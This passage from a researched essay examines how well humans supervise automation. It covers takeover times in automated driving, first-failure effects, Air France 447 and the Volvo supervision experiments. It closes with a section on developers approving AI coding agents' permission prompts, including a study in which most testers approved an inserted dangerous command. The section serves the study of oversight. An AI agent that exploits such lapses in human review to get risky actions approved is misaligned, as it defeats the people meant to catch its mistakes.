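Pilot Assist would then have to reduce risk by about 18% at any given level of attention to keep overall risk from rising. It plausibly could, but the Volvo study was not designed to measure crashes.

Insurance data are less encouraging. IIHS said in 2020 that adaptive cruise control might have safety benefits beyond those of collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, but that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed similar benefits from adding lane centring. In September 2024, Reagan and colleagues still considered it unclear whether drivers are safer with partial automation than without it. They contrast this with crash-prevention systems such as automatic emergency braking, which have repeatedly been followed by lower crash rates. One likely reason is that emergency braking does nothing on an ordinary drive,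 so it gives the driver little reason to look away.

Fatal crashes can't settle the question. Ian Reagan of IIHS said in 2020 that investigators had found driver disengagement to be a major factor in every fatal crash involving partial automation that his team had seen. But investigators study crashes that happened, and there are no equivalent records of crashes that the automation prevented.

Comparing crash rates is difficult too, because people choose when to use these systems. Strayer and colleagues found that drivers used automation less when the driving was demanding. Miles with the system on are therefore easier than miles with it off, so a simple comparison makes the automation look safer than it is. Researchers can instead compare cars of the same model with and without the feature, but people who pay extra for it may drive differently from those who don't.

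How much drivers use the automation also matters. Group A used Pilot Assist for only 7% of its recorded motorway time and group C for 35%, while Strayer's drivers used automation more than 70% of the time. If a system cut crashes by 20% while switched on, but owners used it for only 7% of their driving, their total crashes would fall by about 1.4%, which would be hard to detect in insurance claims. Two larger effects could also cancel out in the claims, if the automation prevented some crashes and distraction caused about as many others. In that case, manufacturers could reduce crashes by keeping the automation and finding a way to keep drivers attentive.

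## How long does it take a person to take over?

A driver who has stopped watching the road can still prevent a crash if there is enough time to look up, work out what is wrong and act. In simulator experiments, drivers typically steer or brake two to four seconds after a takeover request. This typical range doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and drivers who respond quickly may still do the wrong thing.

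### The steps of a takeover

Researchers break a takeover into steps and have a measure for most of them.

| Step | Common measure |
|---|---|
| Notice the request | gaze response time, until the eyes leave the other task |
| Look up | eyes-on-road time |
| Put hands and feet on the controls | hands-on-wheel time, feet-on-pedal time |
| Understand the scene | no direct timing; mirror checks, eye tracking and questionnaires |
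| Decide what to do | no direct timing; the time until a lane change includes it |
| Act | takeover time, often until the wheel turns by 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by 10% |
| Stabilise the car | time until steering, lane position and speed settle |

The steps overlap, and drivers can skip some of them. A driver who stamps on the brake at the first beep has a very short takeover time but may not have understood the scene at all. Some researchers stop timing earlier, when the driver presses a button or touches the wheel, so two published takeover times may not measure the same thing.

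Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, timed several steps of the takeover separately. In a simulator in Delft, 57 drivers had seven seconds to take over before reaching a crash on a motorway, and the researchers analysed 466 takeovers. Drivers who had been more alert and more aware of their surroundings pressed the takeover button and looked back at the road sooner. Takeover time depended more on spare capacity, the gap between how capable drivers felt and how demanding they found the task, so a driver who looks up promptly may still be slow to take over.

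Stabilising the car takes longer than any other step in the table. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) combined data from two simulator experiments on city roads and found that steering and speed settled eight to ten seconds after the takeover. Heart rate and sweating took longer to return to normal. The warning times in the studies it reviewed averaged about six seconds, so many drivers would reach the hazard before they were driving normally again. In an earlier experiment by the same group, some drivers pressed the brake, which counts as taking over on the usual definition, but then did nothing more to avoid a collision.

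### What 129 studies found

The standard reference on takeover time is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The automation was at Level 2 or above and allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and only five used real cars.

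The study analysed the data in three ways. First, it compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a device in hand. This method gives the best evidence of cause, because little else differs between the two conditions. Second, it calculated correlations between average takeover times and 18 features of the experiments. Third, it fitted a statistical model to all the averages to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

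Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers near the bottom of the range only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, while those at the top had a 60-second countdown.

The next table compares the within-experiment differences with the model's estimates. The model's baseline is an urgent takeover at Level 3 or above, with an estimated time of 2.15 seconds. In this baseline, the driver hears an alert while doing a visual task, isn't holding a device and doesn't have to account for other traffic.

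| Change | Difference within experiments | Model estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | from 2.15 to 3.43 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | from 2.15 to 2.71 s |
| Doing a visual task with free hands | +0.29 s | from 1.95 to 2.15 s |
| An audible alert | −1.41 s (compared with a visual alert alone) | from 2.66 to 2.15 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | from 2.15 to 2.58 s |
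| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | not included |

The within-experiment figures for audible alerts and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds faster when they received a request of any kind than when they received none. This difference matters at Level 2, where the driver may have to notice the problem unaided.

Holding a device delays takeover more than a visual task alone does, probably because drivers have to put the device down and move their arms. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this movement takes longer than noticing and processing the warning. They conclude that drivers shouldn't be allowed to use handheld devices if a takeover might be urgent. The United Nations rule requires the car's own display to switch off, but the car can't make the driver put down a phone.

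People take over faster with practice, which suggests that the averages are too short for a first real failure. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part under several conditions, so many of the recorded times come from drivers who had taken over minutes earlier. An owner may go months without a request. Whether these experiments predict a first real failure at all is a separate question.

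### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

Drivers take over more slowly when they have a larger time budget. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. Drivers act as fast as they can when a collision is seconds away, but when they have more time, they check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking over. Many drivers weren't trying to be as fast as possible, which may also be why comparisons of younger and older drivers showed no consistent effect of age, even though reactions slow with age.

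Part of the effect comes from how researchers measure takeover time. If the car hits an obstacle after five seconds, they can't record a takeover time longer than that. The averages also left out drivers who failed to react, so results can look best when drivers have the least time.

Drivers can take longer to take over when they have a longer time budget, but they still have more time to spare. In one experiment, they took 2.07 seconds on average with a three-second budget and 3.08 seconds with a fifteen-second budget, leaving less than one second in the first case and almost twelve in the second. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles published from 2010 onwards, includes this experiment. Two of the other experiments it lists found almost no change or a slight decrease in takeover time with longer budgets.

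The review found no single takeover time that fits all situations, and researchers recommend time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues therefore propose adaptive budgets, in which the car would predict how long the driver needs in the current situation, add a buffer, and issue the takeover request that far ahead. They hypothesize, without fitting a curve to data, that outcomes improve as the budget grows and then decline slowly once it is longer than necessary. The decline would come more from discomfort, inefficiency and drivers dismissing an early request as a false alarm than from drivers being less able to respond.

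Adaptive budgets are sensible in principle but have two problems in practice. First, takeover time is hard to predict. In the Delft experiment, the best model was still wrong by 0.88 seconds on average, and its inputs included answers that drivers gave after the takeover, which no car could have in advance. Second, the right size for the buffer is uncertain. From the recommended budgets, Liang and colleagues calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But in eight of the eleven studies they list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the 6 seconds may partly reflect which budgets the experimenters happened to test.

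At 95 km/h, the car must also detect the problem from 26 metres further away for each second added to the time budget. Zhang and colleagues favour improving the sensors over inventing new kinds of alert, which they expect to make little difference to takeover times.

Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis reviewed 51 studies of takeovers at Levels 2 and 3. They found that takeover time rose by 1.8% for each additional second of time budget, which agrees in direction with the earlier work. Contrary to Zhang and colleagues, they found that takeover times were 37% longer for urgent requests and shorter in heavier traffic. The two reviews may have classified urgency differently. Heavier traffic could plausibly lengthen or shorten takeovers, since it gives a driver more to check after the request but may also keep the driver more alert beforehand. Until someone resolves the conflict, a safety argument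 shouldn't claim faster takeovers on the basis of urgency or traffic.

### When a fast takeover is a bad one

In the earlier lorry example, the car is 200 metres from the lorry and travelling at 95 km/h. A driver who brakes after one second needs a steady deceleration of 2.0 m/s² to stop in time. A driver who spends two more seconds checking the mirrors needs 2.9 m/s², less than half of the 6 m/s² that the example assumed. A third driver, startled by the alarm, brakes at 6 m/s² after one second and stops about 115 metres short of the lorry, perhaps after being hit from behind by another car. This is probably the worst choice of the three, even though the third driver reacted as quickly as the first.

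Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with short time budgets or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. According to a summary by NRSO, a road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens, the Athens review links shorter takeover times with harder acceleration and braking, sharper sideways movements and less steady lane keeping. The review also found a moderate increase in crash rates.

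These correlations show that a manufacturer can't demonstrate a good takeover by measuring takeover time alone. A driver who swerves into an occupied lane after 1.5 seconds would pass such a test. The correlations don't prove that taking over more slowly would be safer, because drivers take over fastest in the situations that are already most dangerous.

### The slowest drivers

For a safety argument, the average takeover time matters less than the share of drivers who take longer than the time available. Takeover times are skewed, with most drivers fairly quick and a long tail of slow ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that in experimental conditions where drivers are slower on average, their takeover times tend to vary more, which makes them less predictable. The correlation between the mean and the standard deviation across conditions was 0.82.

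An illustration with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed times, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. For a mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the logarithm has

$$\sigma^2 = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{m^2}\right), \qquad \mu = \ln m - \frac{\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the share of drivers who need longer than $t$ seconds is

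$$P(T > t) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take a budget of ten seconds.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Share over 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.5 s | 0.3% |
| 6 s | 1.5 s | 1.4% |
| 6 s | 3 s | 9% |

If the mean doubles and the spread stays the same, about five times as many drivers run out of time. If both double, about 35 times as many do, and the manufacturer would have to double the budget to 20 seconds to bring the share back to 0.3%. If lateness were the only way to fail, the hazard would have moved from ISO controllability class C1 almost to the bottom of C2. An engineer who tracked only the average would have seen it rise by three seconds and stay well within the budget.

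The correlation compares different experimental conditions, so it doesn't prove that the same drivers become slower and more variable after a year with the car. The lognormal curve describes only people who eventually respond. If one driver in 200 is asleep and never responds, that adds half a percentage point to the share who don't take over in time, which is more than the whole tail in the first row, and a longer budget may not help. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to estimate crash risk or set a safe budget, partly for this reason.

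### Air France 447

Airline pilots often have more time than drivers, because an aircraft in cruise has nothing nearby to hit. But they may find it harder to work out what has gone wrong. A driver who looks up can usually see a stopped lorry ahead, whereas a pilot at night has to infer the problem from instruments, some of which may be wrong.

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. According to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), investigators from the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual automatic protection against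 a stall, in which the wings lose lift because their angle of attack is too high.

| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up while correcting a roll |
| 5 s | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 s | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 13–20 s | He reads out messages from the aircraft's warning display in a disorganised way |
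| 31 s | The airspeed on the left display becomes valid again |
| 45 s | He starts calling the captain |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts again and sounds continuously for 54 seconds |
| 97 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end |

FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft left its flight envelope (the range of conditions in which it can fly safely) two seconds after the stall warning returned, and everyone on board died.

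This was an excellent takeover by the definition used for drivers. The pilot flying took the controls almost at once, and within about eleven seconds his colleague had noticed that the speed readings were missing. They had roughly another 35 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, about five times the seven seconds commonly given to drivers in experiments. But neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, though both had practised a version of it in a simulator within the previous six months.

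The BEA's explanation is mostly that the crew had difficulty diagnosing the fault. The autopilot alarm was far more noticeable than the change in the speed readings, so the crew first learned that something was wrong but not what. The warning display listed several consequences of the fault without naming the fault. It gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. The simulator exercise had not included this stream of messages. A separate alert, the C-chord, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds. Competing alarms also burdened the 737 MAX crews. In similar incidents, almost all crews who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant.

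The crew's own actions also reduced the time they had. In the lorry example, distance and speed fix the available time before the driver does anything, but here the pilot's repeated nose-up inputs took the aircraft into the stall.

### Startle and surprise

Psychologists distinguish startle from surprise, though accident reports and training guides often use "startle" for the whole reaction. Startle is a rapid reflex to something sudden and intense, such as the bang of a lightning strike. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2024) notes that surprise lasts longer than startle, and that a mismatch the pilot can't resolve may lead to stress and a loss of situation awareness. SKYbrary's *Startle Reflex* describes surprise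 as common in flight and true startle as rare.

Startle may also interfere with thinking through stress, and surprise through the mental effort of making sense of the situation, according to earlier research summarised by Chen, Landman and colleagues. The Flight Safety Foundation reports a pilot study citing an estimate that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds. On flight 447, 30 seconds would have been most of the time before the continuous stall warning, but that is the upper figure for a strong startle, and nobody can tell how strongly the pilots were affected.

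The BEA attributes the excessive first pull on the controls to startle and emotional shock, and considers the surprise normal for any crew. It finds it much harder to explain why the pilot kept pulling up. The pilot flying had wanted to climb above the cloud before the alarm, and the BEA lists as one possibility that the pilot was more or less consciously carrying out that plan. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, similarly warns that startled or surprised pilots can abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

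More time would not necessarily have solved this problem. The left display showed the correct speed again 15 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The pilot flying sat on the right, where the reading stayed wrong for about half a minute longer, partly because his colleague had switched its data source while trying to help. A message saying that the airspeed was unreliable would probably have helped them more than another ten seconds.

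## Do takeover experiments predict the first real failure?

The pilots of flight 447 had practised a version of their emergency within the previous six months, while participants in takeover studies have often practised theirs within the previous hour. Anyone who bases a safety argument on such a study is inferring that because the participants coped, owners will cope when their own system fails after years of use.

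Let $p_k(t)$ be the probability that a person misses the $k$-th failure they encounter, after $t$ hours of use. The safety argument depends on $p_1$ after hundreds of hours, but most experiments measure an average of $p_1, p_2, p_3$ and so on after less than an hour. That average can be used to estimate $p_1$ after hundreds of hours only if five things carry over from the experiments to long-term use.

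| | Typical experiment | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | participants know something will happen | nothing has happened for months |
| Exposure | minutes, or a few hours at most | hundreds of hours |
| Motivation | a crash costs nothing, but researchers are watching | a crash can kill, and usually nobody is watching |
| Scenario | one clear hazard, usually with a takeover request | any fault, perhaps without a request |
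| Population | whichever volunteers are easy to recruit | anyone who buys or borrows the car |

Some participants may take less care in a simulator because they can't get hurt, which would make them look worse than owners. But expectation and exposure both seem likely to make them look better. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), which reports two simulator experiments on takeover requests, acknowledges that real drivers may react more slowly than its participants did, because automated stretches on the road are longer and interventions are rarer. One of the experiments used longer automated stretches to reduce this problem, but some participants could still predict roughly when the takeover would come.

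### The first-failure effect

People respond worse to the first unexpected automation failure than to later ones, which human factors researchers call the first-failure effect. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman studied this with automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. One group did the same three flight tasks as in the complacency experiments (tracking, fuel management and watching the engine gauges), a second group only watched the gauges, and a third did a simple vigilance task.

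People doing all three tasks were worse at noticing the automation's single failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they monitored without automation. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The simple vigilance group also did worse when the failure came late, but people who only watched the gauges did equally well early and late.

The experiment shows that a single failure is easy to miss, and easier to miss after twenty quiet minutes. It included no second failure, so it can't show whether a second would have gone better. The best evidence for that comparison comes from aviation. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 35 flight simulator studies of rare events, such as another aircraft straying onto the runway. An event counted as truly surprising if, for example,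 it came on the last landing of a series in which nothing else had gone wrong, and as merely unexpected if a different system had failed earlier in the experiment. Pilots missed 50% of the truly surprising events outside the cockpit window and 23% of the merely unexpected ones.

Pilots who had experienced a single earlier failure, even of something else, missed less than half as often. The two figures come from different studies with different pilots, so other differences may account for part of the gap. However, a computer model of attention gave similar results. When Wickens and colleagues set the pilot's expectation of an event to zero in one case and slightly above zero in the other, the predicted miss rates were within 15 percentage points of the observed ones.

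The kind of failure may also matter. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes between wrong advice and no advice as the first failure of a decision aid that has always been right. An experiment that always issues a takeover request tests neither, because the request alerts the driver that something is wrong.

Slides published by the US National Academies describe a "black swan" as an automation failure so rare that the typical user never experiences one. The few users who do will probably experience only one, so data on how people handle their third or fourth failure are of little use.

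### What an average hides

In the Delft experiment described earlier, Liang and colleagues had each driver take over nine times, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. With 57 drivers and 466 analysed takeovers, at most one takeover in eight was a driver's first, and even those followed a practice drive. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), which uses the same timing, explains that a ten-minute practice drive familiarises participants with the takeover process and so reduces learning effects. Practice helps when comparing two warning designs, since learning would blur the comparison, but it excludes the driver's first unpractised response, which is the one the safety argument is about.

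Suppose a driver's first takeover is $d$ seconds slower than each of the others. The average over $n$ takeovers then understates the first by

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\, d.$$

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over one second faster the second time than the first. If each driver takes over nine times and keeps that gain in all eight later takeovers, the published mean takeover time would be 0.89 seconds too short for a first failure.

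Misses are affected more seriously. If 30% of drivers miss the first failure and 3% miss each of the next eight, the average miss probability is

$$\bar p = \frac{0.30 + 8 \times 0.03}{9} = 0.06.$$

A manufacturer who used this average would rate the hazard C2, although it is well inside C3 on a first failure. Both miss rates are invented, but the experimental design they illustrate is common. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, drivers met an event about once a minute. They still responded later with Level 2 automation than when driving by hand, so experiments with frequent events can detect some effects of automation, but they can't measure the effect of a long quiet period.

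### Half an hour behind a lead car

Volvo came much closer to staging a real first failure. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, on a track near Gothenburg. Each supervised a car that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled lead car at up to 70 km/h. After the supervised car had driven nearly flawlessly for 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane, leaving the driver about three seconds to respond. Drivers could have glimpsed the object earlier, from a bend about eleven seconds before reaching it.

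| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | told to supervise, no reminders | the car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered, only 1 of them before it braked |
| 2 | 16 | two-page manual, reminders to watch the road | 5 crashed |
| 3, hands free | 30 | classroom training, reminders to watch the road | 7 crashed |
| 3, hands on wheel | 30 | same training, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 crashed |

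Without reminders, drivers became very inattentive within half an hour. In the first experiment, eleven of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds, one of them for almost 40 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the object appeared. In the second, a message appeared whenever a driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds. With these reminders, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, but nearly a third of the drivers still hit the bag.

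In the second and third experiments, the car did not brake for the object, and 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 19% to 39%, so even its lower end is well above the 10% at which a hazard becomes C3. Of the 76 drivers, 30 were required to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, and seven of the nine already had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the impact. The requirement made no detectable difference, although a comparison with 30 drivers in each group could have missed a modest benefit.

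The second experiment also included an earlier failure. After 15 minutes the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 crashed into the bag, with little sign that the first failure had prepared them for the second. Victor and colleagues suggest that experience with one kind of failure may not help with another, or that trust recovers within 15 minutes. Drivers may also have learned from the drift that they didn't need to intervene, because the car eventually steered itself back if they did nothing.

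### Were the drivers waiting for the car to act?

Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed had seen the object but expected the car to deal with it. Many of them said so in interviews afterwards. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video to time each step of the drivers' responses, and grouped the same 76 drivers by how much each had trusted the car to handle the object.

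| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |
| First visible sign of surprise (median) | 7.6 s before the object | 7.3 s before |
| Hands on the wheel, if not there already (median) | 1.2 s before | 2.4 s before |
| Started to steer (median) | 1.1 s before | 1.9 s before |

Four drivers fell between the two groups, and none of them crashed. The timing supports the expectation account better than the interviews do. Judging by when they showed surprise, the high-trust drivers noticed something unusual about as early as the other group. But they took longer to respond, which makes sense if they were waiting for the car to act.

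The link between trust and crashing calls for caution, though, because the drivers rated their trust after the event, when they knew whether they had crashed. Those who hit the inflatable car without steering may have reported high trust to explain why they hadn't steered. High trust was also not enough to cause a crash, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object.

Attention seems to have played some part too. All but one of the 76 drivers watched the road throughout the last two seconds, which is what "eyes on threat" in the original paper's subtitle refers to. But in the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash.

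The training result is the hardest to interpret. Drivers in the third experiment had spent half an hour in a classroom, where they were taught that the car did not detect objects on the road and watched a video of this happening. They crashed about as often as drivers who had only read the manual (27% against 31%). Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of faultless driving may have overridden the lesson. But nobody asked the drivers just before the event what they expected the car to do, so the lesson may never have changed their expectations.

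Some drivers also said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. They may have been trusting the experimenters as much as the car, and trust in the experimenters would not carry over to a motorway. Expectation still seems to be the main reason the drivers acted late, but a stronger test would change only what drivers expect.

### Pilots who knew what was coming

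Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams came close to doing this in 2013. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from the standard training programme: a stall, wind shear near the ground, and an engine failure during takeoff. Each pilot faced every emergency both in the form familiar from training and at a moment when they had no particular reason to expect it.

When the emergencies came in their familiar form, the pilots responded correctly and nearly identically. When the same emergencies came as a surprise, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely between pilots. Since the same people faced the same emergencies, a lack of skill can't explain the difference. Casner and colleagues argue that routine training gives pilots plenty of practice in carrying out a response but very little in recognising when they need it. The experiment was small, and making an emergency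 unexpected also changed some of its circumstances.

*Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* points to the same conclusion. In its experiment, Boeing 737 pilots who had never stalled the real aircraft faced a surprise stall in a simulator, and fewer than a quarter strictly followed the recovery procedure from their briefing.

The two studies show that passing an announced test is weak evidence of how someone will perform in an unannounced emergency, even for professionals who take such tests regularly. Neither study is about people waiting for automation to act, so they don't settle the Volvo case.

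### Simulators, missing crashes and small samples

Researchers rely on simulators because they can't stage a likely collision in real traffic. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) suggest that the results may have relative but not absolute validity. In that case, researchers could use a simulator to learn which of two warnings works faster, but not how many seconds a driver would need on the road.

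Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 papers and found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simpler experiments that used low-fidelity simulators and gave drivers no second task. These features tend to occur together, so the review can't separate the effect of the equipment from that of an easy scenario. Either way, a manufacturer that tests with a simple set-up will probably overestimate how well drivers take over.

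Drivers sometimes respond faster on real roads than in simulators, according to on-road research cited by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* They became faster still over repeated rides. The paper's own experiment, published in 2025, took eight professional driving assessors through Dutch traffic jams in a car that a hidden human drove. The assessors stayed attentive even though the simulated system was at Level 3, which allowed them to look away. But they received 88 takeover requests between them, about one every seven minutes, and knew that the automation was simulated. Their attentiveness is therefore weak evidence of how a commuter would respond after months without a request.

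Many studies also leave out the worst outcomes. Only eight of the 36 papers reviewed by Soares and colleagues report a crash rate. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, by Cao, Zhou and colleagues, found that seven of 71 papers counted collisions. In the Volvo experiments, about ten of the 21 drivers who crashed never steered, so an average of steering times would normally omit them. Pipkorn and colleagues included them by recording the moment of impact as their response time, though this still treats them as having responded.

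Small samples are as much of a problem here as in the controllability test. Repeating the event nine times with the same people produces more data points, but each person still experiences only one first failure.

### What a usable experiment needs

To support the safety argument, an experiment would need to give each participant one surprise, after long use of the system and without a practice takeover. It would report how many people failed to prevent the harm as well as how quickly the others acted. It would also need a comparison group of new users who face the same surprise, to separate the effect of long use from the difficulty of the scenario. A third group driving by hand would show how many attentive drivers crash anyway. The Volvo experiments had no such group, but all 26 low-trust drivers avoided the object, which suggests that an alert driver usually could.

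The Munich experiments described earlier, reported in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), come closest among recent studies. They ended five simulated 25-minute commutes with an unannounced failure. The researchers asked participants to imagine heading home after a busy day, and put a phone holder and a tablet with videos within reach. The car had a driver monitoring system that followed current European rules, but the researchers still called the number of critical responses to the failure alarming.

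The design has several strengths, especially for the 22 drivers whose system had handled everything until then. But five drives add up to about two hours of use, which a commuter driving 25 minutes each way reaches on the third day. The experimenter also reminded participants before every drive that they had to monitor the system, and car owners get no such reminder. *How Can I Trust You?* directly varies when the failure occurs, placing it at the start or end of a third 15-minute drive, but its 40 drivers used the system for at most 45 minutes across the three drives.

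Records from ordinary driving solve the exposure problem, but like the disengagement records discussed earlier, they can't show how many failures drivers missed. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that many Level 2 interventions have no takeover request from which to time the driver's response, so it measures how long before the logged disengagement the driver first acted.

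The remaining obstacle is sample size. If new users missed 10% of first failures and experienced owners missed 28%, a study would need roughly 75 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 5% and 10%, which would still double the rate of harm, it would need about 435 in each group. The Munich groups had 22 and 23. No laboratory could keep hundreds of volunteers in a simulator for a year, so the participants would have to be existing owners, as suggested for the controllability test. A manufacturer could invite them to a test track, tell them they were evaluating something else, and have a car of the same model fail once.

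## Do people who supervise AI agents change too?

Car makers would struggle to stage one unannounced failure for each of hundreds of owners. Such tests are much easier to run in software, and Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, has done something similar with people supervising an AI agent. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands on a computer or sending messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, long asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. A safety argument based on these prompts depends on the person refusing dangerous requests, so it must include a miss probability for the ones they fail to refuse, just as a safety argument that depends on a driver must include one for the failures the driver misses.

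Supervising an agent differs from driving in other ways. The supervisor needs to understand what a command would do, but doesn't need a skill like steering. The agent waits for an answer, so there is usually no time budget, and an absent supervisor does no harm. The danger is that the supervisor approves a command too hastily. A developer may also answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, nearly all of them harmless, while a driver may go months without a takeover request.

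### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

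People may check less once they have seen the agent work, but Anthropic prefers the explanation that they stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, so this change of method would explain both trends. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) fits this explanation because the developers it describes had other agents do routine reviews, then inspected what was left. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise describes oversight that starts during planning and continues through verification. A count of approvals would miss most of that oversight.

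The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they look. According to Anthropic, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the most common reasons, though some corrections may have prevented one. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

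The comparison also has a selection problem. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been keener on automatic approval from the start.

Both readings could be true of the same person, who might watch closely for an agent that has misunderstood the task but hardly at all for one about to delete the wrong files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. While 65% said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 34% said they did so when it was about to run a risky command. Most of the developers (64%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was nearly as high (61%) among those who carefully reviewed most or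 all of the agent's code. Careful code review can't replace reviewing the agent's actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. High approval rates don't by themselves show that supervision is lax, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect supervisor would still approve 99.9% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, which is more telling because it suggests that they push back when they have something substantial to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

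To measure misses directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, which gives a miss probability of 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 88%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

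This design has a large sample and only one surprise per person, both of which most takeover experiments lack. But the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might read more carefully. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, which would explain part of the decline. Anthropic was also announcing a replacement for manual approval, which gave it an interest in the result. Even if real developers refused dangerous commands four times as often as these testers, they would still miss almost half of them.

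People catch far fewer problems as a session goes on, but harm increases by only about a seventh, because the probability of a miss is already about 83% at the start and rises to 95%. As with the 737 MAX, the main mistake in a safety argument would be to assume that the human performed well to begin with.

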